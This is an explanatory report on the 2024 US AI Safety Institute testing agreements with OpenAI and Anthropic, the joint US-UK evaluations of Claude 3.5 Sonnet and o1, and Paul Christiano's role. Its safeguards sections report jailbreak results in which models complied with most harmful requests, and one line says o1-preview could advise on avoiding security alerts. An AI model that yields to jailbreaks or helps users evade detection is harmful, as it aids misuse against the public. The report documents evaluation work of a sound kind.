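# The US AI Safety Institute's pre-deployment testing agreements and Paul Christiano's role, 2024

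## What did the August 2024 agreements give the US AI Safety Institute?

The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) was a US government office that tested advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. On August 29, 2024, it announced agreements with two leading developers, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude). The agreements set up a way for the institute to examine each company's major new models before and after their public release. By the end of the year, US AISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), had tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and published a report on each.

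Paul Christiano was US AISI's head of AI safety during these months. He is a prominent researcher in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Whether any of this counts as his achievement depends first on what the agreements provided, which is not fully clear from the public record.

### An institute without a veto

The institute supported the new responsibilities that President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave the Commerce Department. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's agency for measurement science and technical standards. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, dates the institute's first announcement to November 2023. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) dates its formal start to February 2024, when the government introduced Elizabeth Kelly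 as director.

NIST's announcement of the agreements, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, described the institute's task as developing tests, evaluations and guidelines that would speed up safe innovation. NIST is not a regulator, and neither the institute's stated task nor anything made public about the agreements included a power to block a release. If testers found something alarming in an unreleased model, they could tell the developer and suggest a fix, but the company would still decide whether to release it.

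Early testing is still useful, mainly because developers otherwise evaluate their own models. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, from June 2024, describes one such evaluation. Anthropic wrote tests of the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, its skill at hacking exercises, and its ability to write professional-quality code. The company set numerical "thresholds of concern" in advance. If the model had crossed one, a council of Anthropic staff and outside specialists would have decided whether to test more intensively or add protections. The model crossed none, and Anthropic concluded that it posed no risk of catastrophic harm. Anthropic may have done all of this well, but it chose the tests and thresholds while also having a product to launch, so a second opinion from people with no stake in the launch is worth having. A government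 can also draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that a private firm lacks.

A developer that learns of a problem before launch can retrain the model, strengthen its safeguards (the measures that make a model refuse harmful requests) or delay the launch. After launch, anyone with an account can exploit any problem the testers missed. OpenAI and Anthropic can still patch or withdraw these models then, because they offer them as online services. A developer cannot do that once the public has downloaded a model's files. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo gave a broader reason in April 2024, when the United States and Britain agreed to develop tests together. She argued in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* that the cooperation would help the two countries' AI safety institutes understand AI systems better and issue more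 rigorous guidance.

### Christiano's post

On April 16, 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Paul Christiano the institute's head of AI safety. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists him as one of five additions to the leadership team. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, Christiano led alignment research at the company from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and those predictions serve as the reward for training the first model. Christiano then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit for theoretical research on keeping future AI systems in line with human interests, and launched a project there to evaluate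 developers' newest models from outside. That project is now a separate nonprofit, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), and was originally called ARC Evals, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*. Christiano therefore came to the government with experience in the kind of testing the institute wanted to do.

His official NIST profile, *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), lists his duties. He would "design and conduct tests of frontier AI models" (the most capable of the day), focusing on capabilities that matter for national security. He would also contribute guidance on running such evaluations and putting risk mitigations into practice. The list does not include negotiating access with companies.

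No good public source gives the date he left the post. Christiano's personal website lists technical lead at both US AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) among his past jobs. According to NIST, the Commerce Department re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025. If "head of AI safety" and "technical lead" describe one continuous job, he held it until some time after that change. MATS's *Paul Christiano*, an undated biography from a research training programme, describes him as a technical advisor at CAISI who "previously" ran ARC, which suggests that he became an adviser before he returned to lead ARC in August 2026. He was still a senior advisor at CAISI when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, an appointment that Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that September. The OpenAI Foundation said that in his government role he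 would recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The missing date matters little for the events of 2024, since the evidence shows that he was at the institute both before and after them.

### The published terms and the unpublished texts

Each company signed its own memorandum of understanding with US AISI. According to NIST, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute and the companies would research together how to evaluate capabilities and safety risks, and how to reduce those risks. US AISI also planned to work closely with UK AISI to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements to their models.

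The agreements gave the institute access to models after release as well as before. Later access is useful because people keep finding new jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, long after a launch. Testers can also give an older model and its successor the same tasks to see how much the newer one has changed.

NIST wrote that each memorandum "establishes the framework" for access, which is weaker than a promise to hand over any particular model. It also wrote that the institute "plans to provide feedback", but did not mention any duty on the companies to act on it or reply.

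The announcement does not specify how many days or weeks of early access the companies promised, who decides which models are "major", what kind of model the testers would get, or whether the institute could publish a finding over a company's objection. The memoranda might settle these points, but NIST did not release them. A spokesperson cited "commercial sensitivities" to the government-technology outlet Nextgov/FCW (*OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*).

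This last gap could affect how much a test reveals. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a model's refusal to discuss nerve agents is little evidence of how much it knows about them. Anthropic described this difficulty in its June addendum. It used internal research techniques to get answers that the model would normally have withheld, to estimate how a version trained only to be helpful would have performed. Anthropic warned that the results might still be too low, because the model's training could lead it to hedge. An outside tester with only the ordinary product would face the same problem without those techniques. A clean result could then mean either that the model lacked a dangerous ability or that it had refused to show it. A promise of "access" does not specify whether testers would get more than the ordinary product.

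The length of access also matters, because someone who intends harm has months to find a way to get good work out of a released model, while a tester has only the time before launch. NIST later said that the joint test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet took place in "a limited period of pre-deployment access". This is equally consistent with a short window set by the memorandum and with a launch date Anthropic chose for its own reasons.

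### How much was new

OpenAI and Anthropic had already made promises about safety testing. They were among sixteen AI developers that made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration between 2023 and August 2024, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Anthropic understood its White House commitment to include targeted testing before any major release, and it read its commitments under a G7 code of conduct and at the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul the same way.

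However, a company can promise to test a model without agreeing to let a particular government office test it, and this difference seems to have mattered in Britain. When Anthropic launched the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it disclosed that UK AISI had tested the model first. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called this a rare move. Despite the industry's promises, the model was understood to be only the second that any developer had submitted to the British institute since its founding the previous autumn, after one from Google DeepMind. If that was right, OpenAI had not yet given UK AISI a model to test, and signing the August agreement was a larger change for OpenAI than for Anthropic.

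In the June test, before US AISI had agreements of its own, it received another institute's findings about an American company's model. UK AISI tested what Anthropic called a "near-final model" and shared the results with US AISI under a memorandum that the two governments had signed in April. The memorandum provided for sharing information about models and for at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model, but it did not oblige any company to do anything. The August agreements gave US AISI direct contact with the developers, and with it the chance to choose its own tests and question a company's engineers. FedScoop judged that the agreements went "deeper" than the White House commitments, largely because they allowed the government to review the models themselves.

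Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, presented the new agreement as a continuation of the British work. It was, at least for Anthropic, which had already let the British government test a model before launch and now arranged for the US government to do the same.

### Voluntary, secret and unenforceable

The most obvious objection to the agreements is that they were not legally binding, as Jackson described them. Jackson compared them with SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI that would have penalized violations. The comparison was natural because the state legislature finished passing the bill on the day NIST announced the agreements. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) also discussed the agreements in the context of a growing push to address catastrophic AI risks through regulation.

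A company that shares its models voluntarily can choose to stop. It would be most tempted to do so when a rival is about to launch or when it suspects that the testers will dislike what they find, which is when an outside test would be most useful. Because the texts of the agreements are secret, an outsider who learned that a model had been released untested could not tell whether the company had broken its word or had never promised to share that model. Another worry is that voluntary testing might be used to argue against mandatory testing. OpenAI had written to California lawmakers with concerns about SB 1047, and on the day of the announcement its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that it was "important that this happens at a national level". Jackson read the remark as a dig at the bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later.

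The companies and the institute responded mostly by defending the idea of outside testing. Clark told Jackson that the institute's expertise would help Anthropic identify and reduce risks. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, hoped that the joint work would offer a framework "that the rest of the world can build on". Kelly called the agreements "just the start". None of these statements addresses the complaint about enforcement, since someone could agree with all of them and still want a law.

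Supporters have a better argument, which is that the institute had no statutory right to demand a model in August 2024. Without voluntary access, it would have had no access, or only second-hand results from the UK's institute. Testing an unreleased model also requires considerable help from its developer, who must set up the connection, explain the system and sometimes provide a special version. A company compelled by law to give access could comply and still offer little of this help. The case for secrecy is weaker. Launch dates and details of unreleased products are plausible commercial secrets, but they would justify blacking out only parts of a memorandum. It is hard to see why the minimum length of access, or the institute's right to publish, should be a commercial secret.

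Within four months, both companies had given the institute access to a model for joint testing before release, which counts in the agreements' favour. These tests cannot show what either company would have done with a model it preferred not to share. The arrangement also depended on the government's continued interest. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order after taking office in January 2025, and Kelly stepped down soon afterwards, as Digital Watch's *US AI Safety Institute director steps down amid uncertainty* reported.

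## What did the joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet find?

The two institutes found that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed about as well as the best released models on some tests and somewhat better on others. They also found that known jailbreaks could get it to comply with most harmful requests. They did not say whether it was safe to release. Anthropic released the model on October 22, 2024. The institutes published their results on November 19 in a technical report and a short summary titled *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), the two had never shared results from parallel tests of an unreleased model until then.

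The two institutes ran separate tests but worked together on methods and on how to interpret the findings. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards.

### From early access to published scores

Staff had limited time with the model. They first ran early versions of their tests on a "development set" of practice tasks and checked the results for anything that might be limiting the model's performance. They adjusted prompts and tools to fix the problems they found, then ran the full tests and corrected a few remaining bugs while reviewing the results. They gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release.

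US AISI and UK AISI needed the practice runs because a badly built test makes a model look weaker than it is. Even so, they expected users to find further ways to improve the model's performance and get past its safeguards. They also spent much less on the tests than hiring people to do the tasks would have cost, so a user with more money and patience might have got better results.

Many of the tests ran the model as an agent, meaning that it used software tools over many steps to complete a task. The testers' program sent the model a prompt with the task, a description of the tools and a record of the steps so far. The model wrote some reasoning and proposed an action, such as running a command. The program carried it out on an isolated virtual computer, added the result to the record and sent everything back to the model. This loop continued until the model finished the task or ran out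 of steps.

An agent can fail at a task once and succeed on the next attempt, so its score depends on how many attempts it gets. Pass@N is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in N attempts. A model that solves a task in two of ten attempts gets full credit for it under Pass@10, but a fifth of the credit under Pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt. Pass@10 makes sense when a user can easily check whether an attempt worked, because failures then do little harm.

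The institutes reported a standard error with each average, which they calculated by dividing the standard deviation of the model's scores across the tasks by the square root of the number of tasks. It estimates how much the average might have changed if they had picked different tasks of the same kind. If a model solves about a third of 40 tasks, the standard error is roughly seven percentage points, so a lead of two or three points could easily be due to the choice of tasks.

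The institutes compared the upgraded Sonnet with three reference models that were already public: the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. If a new model is no better at hacking than one that anyone has been able to use for months, releasing it probably adds little danger. However, the testers had tuned their agents mainly for the two Sonnet models, partly to avoid missing an increase in dangerous ability, and this makes small leads over OpenAI's models hard to interpret. The published scores for UK AISI's cyber tests and both institutes' software tests also leave out o1-preview, OpenAI's newest release at the time, so the "best reference model" in those tests was the better of only two.

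### Biology

US AISI used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. It chose five of the eight question sets: 600 questions on DNA and protein sequences, 33 on cloning (assembling and copying pieces of DNA), 108 on laboratory protocols, 181 on figures from research papers and 244 on tables. LAB-Bench's creators had also collected answers from PhD-level biologists, which gave US AISI a human score for comparison.

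The upgraded Sonnet did significantly worse than these experts on cloning, protocols and figures, and about as well on tables. It did slightly better than them only on the sequence questions, and only when it could write and run Python code with standard packages for analysing DNA. Without those tools, it did much worse than the experts on these questions. The result with tools is the fairer comparison, because the experts had also used software for the sequence questions. It is also closer to real use, since the packages are free to anyone. Tools made no clear difference to the cloning score.

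Sequence analysis is part of most modern biology, including laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. US AISI did not test what the model knew about biological weapons. It acknowledged that a model can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question correctly by ruling out the wrong answers, and suggested studies in which people attempt real laboratory tasks with a model's help. UK AISI also had findings on biology but chose not to publish them, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were more worrying than US AISI's.

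These 2024 scores are out of date as a guide to what AI can do. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models have passed the human score even on the cloning questions.

### Cyberattacks

UK AISI gave the model 47 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the agent must investigate or break into a computer system to find a hidden string of text. It took 15 from a public competition, and its staff and outside specialists wrote the other 32 privately. Private tasks and their solutions are less likely to appear in a model's training data. Experts rated the difficulty of each challenge by skill level, such as "technical non-expert" (for example, a software engineer who knows little about security) or "cybersecurity apprentice" (someone with one to three years of professional experience).

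Within ten attempts, the upgraded Sonnet solved 90% of the 29 non-expert tasks and 36% of the 14 apprentice tasks. The best reference model, the June version of Sonnet, solved 82% and 29%. The apprentice-level gap is a single task, since the upgraded model solved five and the June version solved four. The upgraded model did slightly worse on the private tasks than on the public ones. It may have seen some of the public challenges in training, but UK AISI had too few tasks to tell.

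UK AISI's specialists gave the model hints on some tasks it had failed. On one apprentice-level task, they supplied the correct strategy and an outline of the code, but the model still could not write a working exploit. On a harder task, it regularly found two of three vulnerabilities but could not exploit the most important one. It also failed all eight tasks at apprentice level or above that required planning or carrying out a multi-step attack, although UK AISI said its tests were not designed to cover this skill thoroughly. The model could do many beginners' exercises, but nothing in these results suggests that it could have run a professional attack by itself.

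US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions. The upgraded Sonnet solved 13 of them (32.5%) within ten attempts and the best reference model solved 14 (35%), again a difference of one task. The upgraded Sonnet was narrowly ahead in average success on a single attempt, at 26.5%. US AISI treated both differences as smaller than its measurement error. None of the four models solved any challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

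The agents could take up to 100 steps in each attempt. Cutting the limit to 50 barely lowered the upgraded Sonnet's score, so more steps alone would probably not have helped much, though a better agent design might have. At least one of the four models scored higher on Cybench when US AISI and UK AISI (2024) ran the benchmark again for their December report on o1.

### Software and AI development

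The institutes tested the model's programming ability partly because a model that cannot carry out a cyberattack might still help someone build a specialised model that can. They also wanted to know how much AI could speed up AI research.

US AISI used MLAgentBench, a public set of tasks in which an agent must improve a machine-learning system. In one, for example, it trains a program to identify sea creatures in underwater photographs. The tasks use different measures of success, so US AISI converted each result to a common scale:

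normalized score = (agent's result − baseline result) ÷ (best human result − baseline result)

The baseline was usually the starter code's performance, and US AISI capped scores at 0% and 100%. It dropped four of the original 13 tasks, mostly because setup would have taken the agent too long, and gave each model five attempts at the rest.

The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57%. The best reference model averaged 48% according to the institutes' summary but 46% according to their detailed results table, and the institutes do not explain the discrepancy. With either figure, the lead over the June version was not statistically significant. The upgraded model scored 79% on an image-recognition task where the older one scored 40%, but it scored 10% on a task that involved making a language model run faster, where the older one scored 47%.

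UK AISI used 14 families of tasks, some of which came from METR. The upgraded model succeeded at 66% of the software engineering tasks, nearly the same as the best reference model's 64%. It had a larger lead on the general reasoning tasks, which included finding information, interpreting data and using software tools. It scored 47% on these, against GPT-4o's 35%. These scores are averages across six task families, and about two-thirds of the lead came from one family, in which the model had to work out whether various activities were profitable. That family contained only four versions of the task.

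On machine-learning engineering tasks, the upgraded model succeeded 5% of the time and the two reference models never succeeded. UK AISI also disclosed that it ran some tasks fewer times than intended and might have counted some technical faults as model failures. The upgraded Sonnet was probably somewhat better at programming than its predecessor, but these tests are too small and noisy to measure by how much.

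### Safeguards

The evidence on safeguards was much clearer. UK AISI had developed a jailbreak for the June version of Sonnet, based on a publicly known technique, and tried it unchanged on the upgraded model. The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a public collection, and concerned illegal activities, cybercrime, and chemical and biological weapons or drugs. The upgraded Sonnet complied with 77.8% of the requests on a single try and with 97.8% at least once in five tries.

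The June version had complied with 98.7% on a single try, so the upgrade may have made the model somewhat more resistant. However, a jailbreak tuned to one model usually works less well on another, and two other public jailbreaks gave conflicting results. One worked more often on the upgraded model than on its predecessor (35.7% against 25.0% on a single try), and the other much less often (19% against 53% within 20 tries).

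UK AISI also tested the model as an agent on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks with simulated tools that the institute had developed with the security company Gray Swan AI. The model complied with 12.9% of these tasks without a jailbreak and 84.4% with a simple one.

In its HarmBench scores, UK AISI counted any relevant help as compliance without checking whether it was accurate, so a model could comply with a harmful request and still give a useless answer. To see whether the jailbreak damaged the model's abilities, UK AISI applied it to a set of difficult but harmless science questions. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 60.6% to 60.1%.

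To measure quality more directly, US AISI had an AI grader score the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Without a jailbreak, 98% of the answers got the lowest score. US AISI broke down the scores for four jailbreaks, and with each of them at least half of the answers got a 4 or 5. In a trial, the grader gave the same score as US AISI's staff on only 32 of 50 answers, though it was rarely off by more than one point.

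This grader was a non-public "helpful-only" version of the upgraded Sonnet, which US AISI used because an ordinary model might have refused to grade harmful material. Anthropic therefore provided more than the ordinary product, but the institutes describe using this version only as a grader, not as a subject of their capability tests.

Anthropic's own figures suggest a trade-off in how it trained the model, between refusing toxic prompts and answering harmless ones. In the *Model Card Addendum*, from October 2024, the upgraded Sonnet refused 89.2% of a set of toxic prompts, down from 96.4% for the June version. It wrongly refused 5.3% of harmless prompts from the same source, down from 11.0%.

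The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted stricter AI regulation, was alarmed by the joint biology and safeguard results, calling "dangerous capabilities and weak safety mechanisms" a "terrible combination". It argued that in any other industry, a company whose key product failed key safety tests would recall the product and delay the next version. It also asked what risks less careful companies might be creating, since Anthropic had a reputation for taking safety seriously. At a minimum, it wanted Congress to formally authorize US AISI.

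The institutes described the safeguard results as consistent with earlier research on other public AI systems. UK AISI had done some of that research. Its *Fourth progress report* announced the results of tests that the institute had run in April 2024 on publicly available models. Cybersecurity Dive reported that all five models, which UK AISI did not name, were "highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks".

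The comparison weakens the case for recalling this particular model, because anyone who wanted harmful help could have turned to another one. It does not address the Center's broader complaint about the whole industry. The Center's argument about biology was weaker. Good scores on multiple-choice questions about sequences fall far short of showing that a model can engineer a pathogen, and experts still clearly outperformed the model on protocols and cloning, which are closer to hands-on laboratory work. The tests established that the safeguards were weak, but not how dangerous the model would be without them.

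Safeguards have improved since then. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI found that, for certain kinds of request, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. But it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

### No verdict on the release

US AISI and UK AISI did not set a pass mark, and the Center's comparison with a failed safety test depends on there being one. The institutes warned readers not to treat the results as showing whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They had examined a few areas for a short time, using methods that were still developing, on a version that might have differed from the one Anthropic released. The risk also depends on things they did not test, such as a company's other measures against misuse.

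Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASL) and requires stricter protections for more dangerous models. Based on its own tests, Anthropic judged that the upgraded Sonnet did not need ASL-3 protections in any area, though it had become more capable in all of them. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), the launch announcement, confirmed that the lower ASL-2 standard still applied. Both documents mention the joint test, but neither describes what the institutes found or whether Anthropic changed anything in response, so there is no public evidence that the test affected the release.

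The institutes' published tests did not cover the main new feature of that release, the model's ability to operate a computer by looking at screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. Anthropic assessed this feature separately. The model completed between 15% and 22% of a set of everyday computer tasks, depending on how many steps it could take, while people completed about 72%. Anthropic concluded that the feature did not change the model's safety level.

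## What did the joint test of OpenAI's o1 find?

In most tests, o1 did about as well as the best models already available. The main exception was cryptography, where it solved three hacking challenges that no other tested model could. However, US AISI and UK AISI tested an early version of o1 that had trouble using software tools, so its scores probably understate what the released model could do.

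OpenAI trained o1 to work through a problem at length before answering. It released a preview version, o1-preview, in September 2024 and o1 itself on December 5. The institutes published a technical report and a summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, on December 18. They followed much the same procedure as with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and again they did not judge whether the model was safe to release. They compared o1 with o1-preview, GPT-4o and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

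### An unfinished model

The institutes tested o1's abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, but did not test its safeguards. They gave no reason. One likely reason is that their version of o1 lacked some of the mitigations OpenAI planned for the public release, so jailbreaking it would have revealed little about the final product's protections. The absence of those mitigations may also have helped the other tests by making o1 less likely to refuse.

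The only safeguard results from the time of the launch therefore come from OpenAI and its partners, and were reported in o1's system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model (OpenAI, 2024). In a public jailbreaking contest run with Gray Swan, 6% of attempts to get harmful text out of o1 succeeded, compared with about 3.5% for GPT-4o. OpenAI attributed the higher rate to o1 giving longer and more detailed answers once someone had got past its refusals.

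The tested version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. A badly formatted command can waste one of an agent's steps even if the reasoning behind it is sound. The testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. When some problems remained after the full tests, they went back to the practice tasks and then ran the full tests again. They warned that a version of o1 better suited to tool use might score higher on many of the tests.

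METR's experience suggests how large this effect could be. According to OpenAI, METR tested an earlier version of o1 and found that it seemed to do worse than a public model when run with simple agent software. METR then adapted the software, partly by having it select among six options at each step. o1 then beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet and did about as well as people who had two hours for each task. The comparison with Sonnet favored o1, because Sonnet still used the simple software. But METR also estimated that around 70% of o1's remaining failures were probably spurious, including cases where it did not use the tools correctly.

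In December 2024, the AI commentator thezvi complained in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that OpenAI had published test results for a weaker model than the one it released. thezvi hoped the two institutes had tested the released version and said it would be "very bad" if they had not. The institutes' report soon confirmed that they had not tested that version. thezvi also pointed out that such tests give a lower bound on a model's abilities, while a safety decision needs an upper bound.

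In *Scope of testing*, a section on the versions of o1 that it evaluated, OpenAI described the changes between its near-final version and the later releases as incremental, with the same underlying model, and judged that earlier test results still applied. But the changes included better format and instruction following, and formatting was one of the faults that the institutes had to work around. The institutes did not specify how close their version was to OpenAI's near-final one, so it is hard to know how much the released model had improved. Some gap of this kind is difficult to avoid, because developers keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch. The August agreement also covered access after release, which would have allowed US AISI to repeat the tests on the finished model.

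### Cyberattacks

Specialists at the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped US AISI with its cyber tests. They read transcripts of the models' attempts and gave opinions on how difficult and realistic the tasks were, and on what each model's strengths and weaknesses might mean for real operations. The institutes' summary of the Sonnet test had not mentioned help from any other agency.

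This kind of review can catch things that a score misses, such as a model doing the hard part of a task and then failing because of a trivial slip. The institutes did not publish the specialists' conclusions, so outsiders have only the automated scores.

On Cybench, o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges (45%) within ten attempts. The best reference models, the upgraded Sonnet and o1-preview, each solved 14 (35%). On a single attempt, o1 succeeded about 35% of the time and the best reference model about 30%.

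Each of the ten-attempt scores has a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points. If the models had faced separate sets of challenges, the standard error of the difference between two scores would be √(8.0² + 7.6²), or about 11 points, which is more than the 10-point gap. But they all faced the same 40 challenges, so it is more informative to look only at those where the results differed. o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, so it outperformed each of the 14-challenge models on exactly four challenges and did worse on none. If each of the four had been equally likely to favour either model, the chance of all four going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁴, or one in eight (a two-sided sign test). Researchers usually want a probability below one in twenty before they rule out chance, so this is weak evidence that o1 was better at such challenges in general.

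The evidence on particular challenges is stronger. The three challenges that only o1 solved were all in cryptography. It solved one of them, "Permuted", in all ten attempts, while the four reference models failed it in all 40 of theirs, so luck is not a plausible explanation. It solved another in three of ten attempts and the last in only one, which could have been a fluke. o1 apparently had some skill in cryptography that the other models lacked, even if the test was too small to show a broader advantage.

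o1 showed no such advantage on UK AISI's 47 challenges. Within ten attempts, it solved 79% of the tasks at the "technical non-expert" level, compared with 90% for the upgraded Sonnet. o1 failed every task at apprentice level or above that involved planning or carrying out a multi-step attack. UK AISI had also found that o1-preview could warn users when a technique might set off security alerts and advise them on how to avoid this. It thought o1 could probably do the same, but did not report testing this.

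The institutes gave two different scores for o1 on the apprentice-level tasks. The list of main findings has o1 at 46%, the same as the upgraded Sonnet, but the detailed results and NIST's summary both have o1 at 36% and Sonnet at 46%. According to the detailed results, there were 13 such tasks. Six out of 13 is 46%, but no whole number of tasks out of 13 gives 36%, since four is 31% and five is 38%. The 36% figure is also o1's apprentice-level score for finding vulnerabilities, a narrower category, so someone may have copied it from there. Either way, the two models differ by at most a task or two.

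o1 and o1-preview ranked differently on OpenAI's own hacking tests than on Cybench. With 12 attempts at each task, o1 solved 13% of both the college-level and the professional-level challenges, while o1-preview solved 25% and 16% respectively. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions, and rated o1's cybersecurity risk as low. That rating may have been right, but poor instruction following is little reassurance, because a developer can fix it with a little more training.

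AI models have since become far better at hacking. In 2025, UK AISI tested the first model to complete expert-level cyber tasks, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By 2026, o1 was near the bottom of the institute's chart of the longest cyber tasks each model could reliably complete, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that fixed tests no longer capture how the newest systems behave in realistic settings.

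### Biology

US AISI used the same five LAB-Bench question sets as in the Sonnet test, this time with help from specialists at the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security. UK AISI again kept its biology findings private. o1 scored below the human experts on cloning, protocols, figures and sequences, and about the same as them on tables. With software tools, its score on the sequence questions rose close to the expert level, which the upgraded Sonnet had slightly exceeded.

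The tools made little difference to o1's cloning score, but repetition seems to have helped. US AISI asked each of the 33 cloning questions 20 times and counted only the most frequent answer. By this measure, o1 with tools matched the experts. Unlike Pass@N, this method does not require the user to recognise a correct answer, so a novice could use it too. US AISI did not try it on the 600 sequence questions because of the cost.

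US AISI also tested whether multiple-choice questions make models look more knowledgeable than they are. It removed the answer options from 200 of the sequence questions, in five groups of 40. o1 and the reference models generally did worse without the options. The exception was a group of questions about how many pieces an enzyme would cut a stretch of DNA into, where several models did about as well in either format. Many of o1's wrong answers were very close, such as a length of 380 where the correct answer was 379. A list of options would have exposed an error like that, so the multiple-choice scores probably overstate how well the models can work without options. But marking near misses as wrong may understate how useful the answers would be.

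US AISI remained uncertain what real-world risks o1's abilities in biology might pose. OpenAI was more definite, partly because it assessed biological threats directly, which US AISI's published tests didn't cover. OpenAI rated the risk as medium because it found that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It judged that o1 could not enable non-experts to create one, because they would still lack the hands-on laboratory skills.

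### Software and AI development

o1 did worst, relative to its rivals, on UK AISI's software engineering tasks. It succeeded 50% of the time, against 67% for the upgraded Sonnet. On general reasoning it scored 57%, nearly the same as o1-preview's 58%, and on machine-learning engineering it tied with Sonnet at 2%.

Trouble with tools probably explains part of the software gap. In one family of tasks, "Bugged Tools", a model must use external tools that may be faulty and report any fault it finds. o1 succeeded at 24% of these tasks, the upgraded Sonnet at 72% and o1-preview at 73%. UK AISI listed this family under general reasoning, but its published averages match the task results only if the family is counted as software engineering. Without it, the software scores would be 54% for o1 and 66% for Sonnet. UK AISI had also corrected its agent's worst errors after trial runs with Sonnet and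 GPT-4o, so faults that affected only o1 may have remained.

On MLAgentBench, o1 averaged 48% and the best reference model 49%. When only the best of ten attempts at each problem counted, o1 led slightly, with 81% against 78% for o1-preview. The pattern was similar on UK AISI's shorter tasks, where o1 had a lower average success rate than o1-preview on a single attempt (55% against 60%) but solved the most tasks when it had several attempts. These differences are small enough to be noise, but they are also what one would expect from a capable model that often had trouble using its tools.

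### The same models with different scores

Both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet took MLAgentBench in November and again in December, and both did much worse the second time. US AISI and UK AISI had described nine tasks in their November report. The December report also describes nine, but its results table lists only eight, and the averages cover those eight. The missing task, which involved predicting house prices, does not explain the fall. Removing it from the November results barely changes them:

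| Model | November, nine tasks | November, without house prices | December, eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 58% | 49% |
| June version | 46% | 44% | 30% |

US AISI had changed the test conditions. In November, each model had five attempts at a task and up to 60 messages per attempt. In December, it had ten attempts and up to 100 messages, but its tools could run for no more than two hours in total. US AISI also changed how an agent submitted its work. The extra attempts should not have lowered the average score, but the time limit might have, since many of the tasks involve training a machine-learning model, which can be slow. The institutes did not explain the fall, and with so few tasks some of it could be chance.

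Some individual scores changed much more than the averages. The June version of Sonnet fell from 47% to 3% on the task of making a language model run faster, and rose from 12% to 48% on a task that involved scoring pieces of text.

The cyber scores changed less. The upgraded Sonnet solved 13 Cybench challenges in November and 14 in December. On UK AISI's apprentice-level tasks, it went from solving 5 of 14 (36%) to 6 of 13 (46%).

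OpenAI's o1 and the upgraded Sonnet scored about one point apart on MLAgentBench when both were tested under the December conditions. The gap looks larger across the two reports, at 48% for o1 and 57% for Sonnet, because the 57% was measured under different conditions.

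## Do the agreements and tests show Christiano's influence?

The agreements and tests probably show some of Christiano's influence, mainly in how the US AI Safety Institute tested the models rather than in whether it got to test them. This is an inference from his duties and a colleague's remarks, because no public document records which decisions were his.

### Expectations in spring 2024

NIST employees threatened to resign over Christiano's appointment before it was official, according to VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher*. They feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence to work out how to help others the most, and longtermism is the view that humanity's long-term future should be a priority. One source also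 alleged that officials had rushed the hiring, and the choice reportedly came directly from Commerce Secretary Raimondo.

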